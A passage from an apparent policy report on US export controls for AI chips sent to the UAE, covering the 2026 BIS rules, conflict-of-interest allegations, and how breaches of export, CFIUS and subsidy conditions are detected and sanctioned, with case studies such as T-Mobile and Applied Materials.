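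Critics also allege a conflict of interest. Four days before Trump's inauguration in January 2025, Sheikh Tahnoun and others agreed to buy 49% of World Liberty Financial, a cryptocurrency company the Trump family had recently started, for $500 million. Trump later reported receiving $263 million from the sale, according to the Hindustan Times. *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026) reports that MGX also used World Liberty's digital currency to invest $2 billion in the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. Sydney Kamlager-Dove, a Democratic congresswoman, said the arrangement "smells like it could be an illegal pay-to-play scheme".

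The White House denies any conflict of interest. Kessler testified that he had not discussed chips for the UAE with members of the Trump family or World Liberty executives.

The investments are documented, but no published evidence shows that they caused the rule. The UAE had joined the war on the American side, which alone could explain the reward. The financial ties still make the April decision harder to trust, because the officials who will judge G42 work for a president who profited from a deal with its controlling shareholder. An outside audit with published findings would give the public evidence beyond the officials' word.

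### How the November rule fits with the July rule

Summaries of the November 2026 rule mention a "new" licence requirement for the UAE, but according to Holland & Knight it does not apply to transactions that involve only certain preapproved entities. Those are probably the buyers on the July list, which would mean that G42, Core42 and the eight American companies can continue to buy and that the rule does not reverse what changed in July.

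The requirement is new mainly in its legal form. In July, BIS amended the regulation only for the less powerful of its two groups of advanced chips. For the more powerful group, it relied on an existing worldwide licence requirement and explained when it would enforce that requirement in the UAE. In November, it abolished the worldwide requirement and added one for the UAE to the regulation, with the exception for approved buyers.

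The larger change for the campus is the limit on renting computing to companies from China and other restricted countries. Under the July Federal Register text, approval does not override the end-use rules in part 744 of the regulations, where BIS put the new limit. If Core42 rents 1,000 H100s to a Chinese company, the rental now requires a licence, even though Core42 may buy the chips without one.

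This partly answers a criticism in Just Security, which argued in July that the end of licensing had removed the limits on Chinese remote access to Emirati data centres. There is now a published limit, but it does not apply below 758 H100s, and the confidential licences of 2025 may have been stricter.

The November rule also gives G42 a new use for its Common Operating Picture, since a good record of who used each chip would supply some of the customer information Nvidia now needs before a sale. The November exemption for American companies in Malaysia requires monthly reports on shipments, but the July rule does not require them for shipments to Abu Dhabi.

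G42 and Core42 will lose their licence-free access seven weeks after the February 2027 deadline for existing rentals unless the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) acts. BIS might not make that choice alone, since its *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) credits the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing the November rule.

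If the April approval lapses, the campus can still grow, because OpenAI, Oracle and Microsoft have permission with no expiry date and could continue to bring in chips for themselves. G42 would need a licence for chips that it receives or uses. A lapse would therefore affect G42's own computing business much more than its rental income from American tenants.

### Conditions and evidence in early December 2026

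| Condition or promise | Evidence and verifier | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Standards in the 2024 Microsoft and G42 agreement | Microsoft's checks as a partner | Described as binding; no test made public |
| "Robust" security standards in the 2025 framework | None specified; a working group of the two governments | Political promise, never defined in public |
| Emirati investment in the United States | Investment records; both governments | Political pledge without a published formula |
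| Security and reporting terms of the November 2025 approvals | G42's reports to the Commerce Department | Confidential; not required for licence-free purchases since July 2026 |
| Regulated Technology Environment | G42's logs, access controls and staff screening | Operating, according to the State Department; no published audit |
| Common Operating Picture | G42's data on location, control and use, shown to American officials | Voluntary pilot |
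| Cryptographic tracking of all use | Signed records of tokens | Intended |
| Licence-free chips only for approved buyers | Shipping papers compared with the BIS list | Binding |
| G42 and Core42 become US companies or obtain new approval | Ownership papers, with no definition to test them against; BIS | Due by 6 April 2027 |
| Licence for large rentals to restricted companies | Customer checks, passed to suppliers and BIS | Binding; existing services have until 17 February 2027 |
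| Recovery after an attack | Surprise restoration of distant copies; a lender or tenant could test it | No published requirement |

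## What happens when a condition is broken

Nobody has publicly established that G42 broke any condition on its chips, so the Abu Dhabi campus is not yet an example of how the US government would respond to a breach. Decided cases about phone data, chipmaking machines and state subsidies offer some guidance. Most of them took years, and the penalties were often small compared with the value of the business involved.

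### From detection to sanction

Suppose an export licence lets an operator run 20,000 American chips abroad but forbids it to rent any to Chinese-owned companies. An auditor re-checks a sample of customers and finds that one, which has been renting 1,000 chips for three months, has a parent company in Shenzhen. The auditor sends BIS the ownership papers and the scheduler logs.

BIS decides whether the evidence supports a charge and tells the operator what it is accused of. The operator replies that the Shenzhen company bought the customer only a month ago. If so, the breach lasted one month instead of three, and no check at signing could have revealed the Shenzhen company's ownership. BIS and the operator may settle; if they don't, an administrative law judge hears the case and recommends a decision, and the under secretary who heads BIS makes the final decision.

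A repair period makes sense for a fault that the operator can reverse, such as an open login route. The operator can end a prohibited rental within an hour, but it can't undo whatever the customer computed. Resold chips and copied model weights present the same problem. The licence should let BIS suspend deliveries immediately for breaches like these, while the dispute continues.

Who decides depends on the kind of condition:

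| Step | Export licence | CFIUS agreement | Loan | Virginia subsidy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting the breach | BIS agents, an auditor or the exporter | Monitor, auditor or the company | Borrower or the lenders' tester | Company's annual report, which the state can verify |
| Giving notice | BIS | CFIUS | Lenders or their agent | State development agency |
| Allowing time for repair | BIS | CFIUS, which can negotiate a plan | Loan agreement, or lenders by waiver | Agency's board, joined by a state commission for further extensions |
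| Settling a dispute | Administrative law judge, then the head of BIS | CFIUS, on a petition from the company | Court or arbitrator | Court |
| Imposing the sanction | BIS | CFIUS | Lenders | Agency, with the attorney general collecting |

An authority can also find a breach and impose no penalty. According to the U.S. Treasury's *CFIUS Enforcement*, CFIUS agencies sometimes send a letter recording the violation instead of seeking a fine. They generally do this for first-time, accidental breaches that did no harm. They sent one letter to a company that had failed to prevent unauthorised access to restricted intellectual property. The letter can count against a company that later breaks another condition.

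### Which sanctions still work after delivery

| Sanction | Who imposes it | Effect once the chips are running abroad |
|---|---|---|
| Fine | BIS, CFIUS or a court | Works if the offender has American assets or still needs American permission |
| Suspension of a licence | BIS | Stops further deliveries, while installed chips keep running |
| Refusal of future chips | BIS or the manufacturer | Strong until the operator has all the chips it wants |
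| Withdrawal of maintenance or software | BIS, acting through suppliers | Slow, but grows as parts fail |
| Loan default | Lenders | Can take the campus from its owner, though the lenders may lose money too |
| Clawback | Government that paid the subsidy | Recovers money if the recipient is solvent and within reach |
| Forced sale | CFIUS for American businesses, the host government for a campus abroad | Washington cannot order the sale of a foreign campus |
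| Criminal charges | Prosecutors and courts | Can reach people who live in or travel to a cooperating country |

Withdrawing maintenance is the only one of these sanctions that directly weakens installed chips. BIS can do this with a denial order, which bars a company from dealing in American exports. The denial terms in BIS's *Order Relating to Applied Materials Inc. and Applied Materials Korea* (2026) would also forbid other companies from installing, maintaining, repairing, modifying or testing certain equipment that the barred company holds. These terms refer to items exported from the United States, so BIS might need broader wording for chips shipped directly from Taiwan to Abu Dhabi.

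The effect would be gradual. If 5% of chips failed each year and nobody replaced them, a campus with 100,000 chips would still have about 86,000 after three years. An operator that expected the sanction could also stock spare parts.

*A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026) reports that Nvidia's location software does not let the company disable a chip, but that cloud companies can revoke a customer's access in real time. If Microsoft owns the servers on an Abu Dhabi campus and keeps control of the logins, it can cut off a forbidden customer within minutes, whereas if G42 owns them, the US government has to persuade G42 to do it.

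### T-Mobile

In 2018 the phone company T-Mobile US signed a national security agreement with CFIUS over its merger with Sprint and the foreign ownership of the combined company. CFIUS later found that T-Mobile had not taken adequate steps to prevent unauthorised access to some sensitive data between August 2020 and June 2021. The company had also failed to report some incidents promptly. CFIUS issued a notice of penalty in 2023 and resolved the case in 2024 for $60 million, about three years after the violations ended.

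Treasury does not say in its account what first exposed the breach. The finding about late reports suggests that CFIUS relied at least partly on the company to report it. The penalty equalled less than seven hours of T-Mobile's 2023 revenue, which was about $78.6 billion.

The $60 million fine of T-Mobile was severe by CFIUS's standards. From its creation in 1975 to the end of 2022, the committee issued only two penalties. Export Compliance Daily's *CFIUS Publishes Enforcement Details, Including $60M Fine of T-Mobile* (2024) reports that it had never before named a company it penalised.

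### Applied Materials

Applied Materials is a Californian company that makes ion implanters, machines that fire charged atoms into silicon to change its electrical properties. It used to ship them from Massachusetts to SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker. On 25 September 2020 BIS told Applied that it needed a licence to supply SMIC with certain equipment, including these machines. Applied requested licences. While it waited, it sent partly built implanters and the remaining parts to South Korea, finished the implanters there and shipped them to China.

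Applied's trade staff believed that enough work in Korea made the machines foreign. They took this test from customs law, but the export regulations do not include it. The company's computer system automatically blocked shipments to SMIC, and staff overrode the block whenever a machine passed their checklist. Between March 2021 and June 2022, 54 machines reached SMIC without the required licence. BIS also charged Applied with two attempted shipments.

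In February 2026 Applied admitted the conduct and agreed to pay $252.5 million. BIS (2026) describes this as its second-highest penalty ever and the legal maximum, which is twice the value of the transactions. The settlement came three and a half years after the last attempted shipment and almost five years after the first completed one. The main published evidence is internal company documents that BIS obtained in its investigation. In one message, sent the day after the licence letter, a managing director told staff to go into "hyper drive" on Korea.

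The documents also show that Applied feared losing its business with SMIC, which was worth more than $1 billion a year, including $112 million to $150 million from ion-implanter sales. The fine was about a quarter of the yearly value of that business, or 1% of Applied's total revenue in 2022. Most BIS settlements are far smaller. Kharon, a risk-analysis company, lists three others from early 2026 at around $1.5 million each.

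Besides the fine, BIS imposed a three-year denial of export privileges but suspended it, so Applied can keep exporting if it pays on time and submits two audits of its dealings with China, due in July 2027 and July 2028. Applied earned about 90% of its revenue abroad, so losing those privileges would cost it far more than the $252.5 million fine. The triggers for the denial are late payment and missing audits. An audit that arrived on time and revealed new violations would not activate it automatically, though BIS could bring a new case.

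### Getting a subsidy back

Virginia exempts data centres from sales tax on servers and other equipment if the company meets certain targets, normally investing at least $150 million and creating 50 well-paid jobs within three years. The company can use the exemption before it reaches the targets. If it misses them, it must repay the entire benefit with interest, according to VEDP, the state's economic development agency. Companies reported $1.94 billion in benefits from the exemption in the latest year covered by VEDP's *Biennial Data Center Retail Sales and Use Tax Exemption Report* (2026).

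Few data centres are known to have repaid such benefits. The property firm Kidder Mathews says that clawbacks are rarely triggered and that public reporting has not verified one against a data centre. The second claim may be slightly too strong, because VEDP (2024) mentioned one data-centre clawback that it was closing out. Virginia also gave Compass Datacenters a second extension after the company had received $22.2 million in benefits.

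A clearer case is Virginia's 2018 agreement to give the memory-chip maker Micron $70 million to expand its factory in Manassas. According to VEDP (2025), Micron made 77% of the promised investment but created only 150 of the 1,106 promised jobs. The shortfall in jobs showed that Micron had breached the agreement. In July 2024 Micron returned $37.8 million, about 54% of the grant, and the agreement ended.

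Ohio also recovered less than its officials had recommended. They wanted General Motors to repay all its tax breaks for the Lordstown car plant, which it had closed, but in 2020 the state ordered it to repay only $28 million, according to ProPublica. Both companies could easily afford to pay, which made these cases favourable for the governments.

Recovering money from a failed company is harder. Virginia gave Plasticap $130,000 under a September 2020 agreement and later extended the company's deadline by a year because of the pandemic. When the state demanded the money back in May 2024, Plasticap had abandoned its site without creating any jobs (VEDP, 2025). Civica, which is building a testing laboratory, had also created none of its 51 promised jobs by March 2025, but the state still held its entire $400,000 grant. Officials could recommend giving Civica more time because there was "no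 risk to the funds" (VEDP, *Finance and Audit Committee (FAC) Meeting*, 2025).

A clawback can also require repayment from a party that did not cause the failure. A Nebraska city prepared a data-centre park with help from a public grant, but no data centres came. Data Center Dynamics reports that the city had to repay the state $685,000.

### How large the loss has to be

An operator that considers only money will obey a condition if:

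chance of detection × loss if detected > gain from the breach

The loss includes any part of the gain that the operator has to give up. Suppose it could earn $500 million by secretly serving a forbidden customer and has a 20% chance of being caught. The loss must then exceed:

$500 million ÷ 0.2 = $2.5 billion

If an operator gains $500 million by breaking a condition and has a 20% chance of being caught, a $300 million fine has an expected cost of only $60 million. Better detection would not solve the problem, because even an operator certain to be caught would gain $200 million after paying the fine. Losing a future tranche of chips worth $4 billion has an expected cost of $800 million, which is more than the operator gains from the breach. The $4 billion is what the operator expects to earn from the chips after paying for them, which may be much less than their price.

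The threat shrinks as deliveries continue. If the $4 billion is spread over four equal tranches, only $2 billion remains at stake after two deliveries. At a 20% chance of detection, the expected loss is then $400 million, which is less than the gain from cheating. To deter cheating, the verifier would have to raise the chance of detection above 25% at that stage and above 50% before the last delivery. Checks should therefore become stricter over time, even though officials may be tempted to relax them for an operator they have come to trust.

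The same test applies to the legal limit on BIS fines. If a company knowingly made Applied's shipments for a profit of $40 million, a $252.5 million fine would deter it as long as the chance of detection exceeded about 16%. The same fine would be much too small if the company was trying to keep a customer worth $1 billion a year. BIS accepted that Applied's staff had misunderstood the rules, so Applied may not have made any such calculation.

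Slow cases also reduce the operator's loss. An operator that received a tranche every six months would have all four long before a case as slow as Applied's ended. To prevent this, the supplier would need the right to withhold the next delivery during the investigation.

The formula is least reliable for a government-backed operator, which may want secret computing for intelligence or military reasons and might accept a large financial loss to get it.

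### Whether the threat is credible

The operator also has to believe that the sanction will follow once someone detects the breach. This belief adds another probability:

chance of detection × chance of enforcement × loss > gain

With the $4 billion tranche and a 20% chance of detection, the threat deters the operator only if it thinks enforcement is at least 62.5% likely. The operator's estimate can fall below that for several reasons.

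The government enforcing a condition may want the investment more than it wants compliance. Ohio projected that its data-centre tax break would cost $136 million in fiscal 2025, but reported a cost of nearly $1.6 billion for 2025. When the state considered a pause, business groups and unions warned that investment would go to other states, according to Fortune (2026). Bloomberg Tax's *Data Center Tax Breaks at Risk as States Rethink Cost and Impact* reports that states have avoided outright repeals as they compete for data centres. A company that has watched this debate has reason to doubt that a state would punish it over a missed security test.

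The United States has a similar problem in Abu Dhabi. Hussain (2026), in *U.S.-UAE AI Cooperation*, suggests tying future chip shipments to the UAE's compliance, and notes that the country has no alternative supplier of high-end chips. He also argues that Washington should limit its export restrictions so that Emirati money keeps going into American data centres. Both suggestions are reasonable, but they weaken each other. Emirati officials who know that the United States is counting on their money will worry less about losing the chips.

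The need to keep an ally's goodwill can also discourage enforcement. After the war with Iran, the United States could lose military cooperation that it values more than strict compliance if it refused the UAE chips over a disputed customer record. BIS might reasonably overlook the breach, but other operators would notice and expect the same treatment.

Lenders have their own reason to hesitate, because, as in the earlier loan example, calling a default could cost them more than the breach.

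A smaller sanction is often more credible. Suppose the operator thinks there is only a 30% chance that the government would cancel the whole $4 billion. If the chance of detection is 20%, the expected loss is $240 million. If the government instead withholds a single $1 billion tranche, with a 90% chance of enforcement and an 80% chance of detection, the expected loss is $720 million. The smaller sanction deters the $500 million breach, but it needs much better monitoring.

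### Terms that make enforcement easier

Tranches help because the supplier can enforce the condition by delaying the next shipment. It does not need to find the operator's assets or win a lawsuit, as Virginia's experience with Civica and Plasticap suggests. Many small tranches work better than a few large ones because officials will find it easier to delay 10,000 chips than 100,000. But delaying a small tranche also hurts the operator less, so the threat works only if the operator believes that later tranches could be delayed too.

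Automatic expiry helps the government because the benefit ends if officials do nothing. Under a city council resolution quoted by the newsletter battlegrounddrafts (2026), a data-centre incentive ends on 31 December 2026 unless the company has created the jobs and made the investment. The council can let the incentive end without accusing anyone of a breach, but would have to act to save it, which is politically harder when the company has built nothing. BIS has a similar advantage with G42, whose licence-free access lapses in April 2027. Expiry does not help if officials routinely renew.

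Fixing a sanction in advance leaves less room for lobbying after a breach. Under a Tennessee template described by the Everett Post, a company that creates less than 90% of its promised jobs repays a proportional amount of its grant, and one that creates less than 50% repays all of it. The rule is easy to apply, but the repayment jumps at the 50% threshold. If a company with a $10 million grant repays in proportion to the missing jobs, it owes $5 million at 50% of its target and $10 million at 49%. A few doubtful jobs would then make a $5 million difference, so a verifier should check companies near the threshold most carefully. A repayment scale that rises smoothly would avoid the jump.

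Independent monitors make a breach more likely to be detected, provided the operator's owners can't remove them. In a case that CFIUS resolved in 2024, a company's majority shareholders had arranged for all its independent directors to be removed, which left the security director post vacant and the board's security committee defunct. The company paid $8.5 million. A better agreement would let CFIUS appoint a temporary monitor as soon as the post became vacant, without waiting for a penalty case.

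Public reporting makes it harder for an authority to waive a breach quietly. *Economic Development Incentives 2025* (JLARC, 2025), by Virginia's legislative auditors, found that most completed grant projects met their investment goals but only slightly more than a quarter met their job goals. Voters and legislators can use such figures to ask which companies repaid their grants. An AI campus can't publish details of an open login route while attackers could still use it, but once the operator had repaired the fault, the verifier could publish the date of each breach, its severity and the sanction.

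### The operators' case

Operators have good reasons to want penalties in proportion to the breach. Suppose an operator discovers a vendor login route it accidentally left open. If reporting it means certain loss of a $4 billion tranche, and silence carries a 20% chance of the same loss, the operator is on average $3.2 billion better off saying nothing. If reporting instead costs $10 million in repairs and delay, and concealment still puts the tranche at risk, reporting costs far less. Treasury applies a version of this principle by treating prompt self-disclosure as a reason for leniency.

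Proportion also matters because the evidence can be wrong. A slow network can make a chip seem farther away than it is, and power readings from permitted work can look like those from training. Even when a finding is correct, a tenant may have concealed the breach from the operator. The operator should therefore see the evidence and have a chance to respond before it loses billions of dollars.

Applied's case shows that fault can be hard to judge. The company received the maximum fine even though BIS described its legal reasoning as a mistake, which an operator might call disproportionate. But Applied had sought licences to send the same type of equipment directly from Massachusetts, so it could have asked BIS whether the route through Korea needed one too, and waited for the answer. Applied also feared that SMIC would turn to foreign competitors during the delay, so a licensing agency can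 make it easier for companies to ask and wait by answering such questions quickly.

For operators, the right to appeal is the weakest part of the American system. A company can ask CFIUS to reconsider a penalty, but CFIUS decides the request itself. When BIS brings a case and the company contests it, the head of BIS makes the final decision. A private supply contract or loan can avoid this problem by naming an independent arbitrator.

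Governments can reply that a long appeal would let an operator receive the rest of its chips before anyone ruled on the breach. The parties could meet both concerns by pausing the next delivery immediately and giving the arbitrator 30 days to decide. If a finished 100-megawatt hall were waiting for its chips, a month's delay would cost investors about $20 million, based on the earlier estimate of $200 million a month for a full gigawatt. If the allegation proved wrong, the supplier could give the operator priority in the next round of deliveries.
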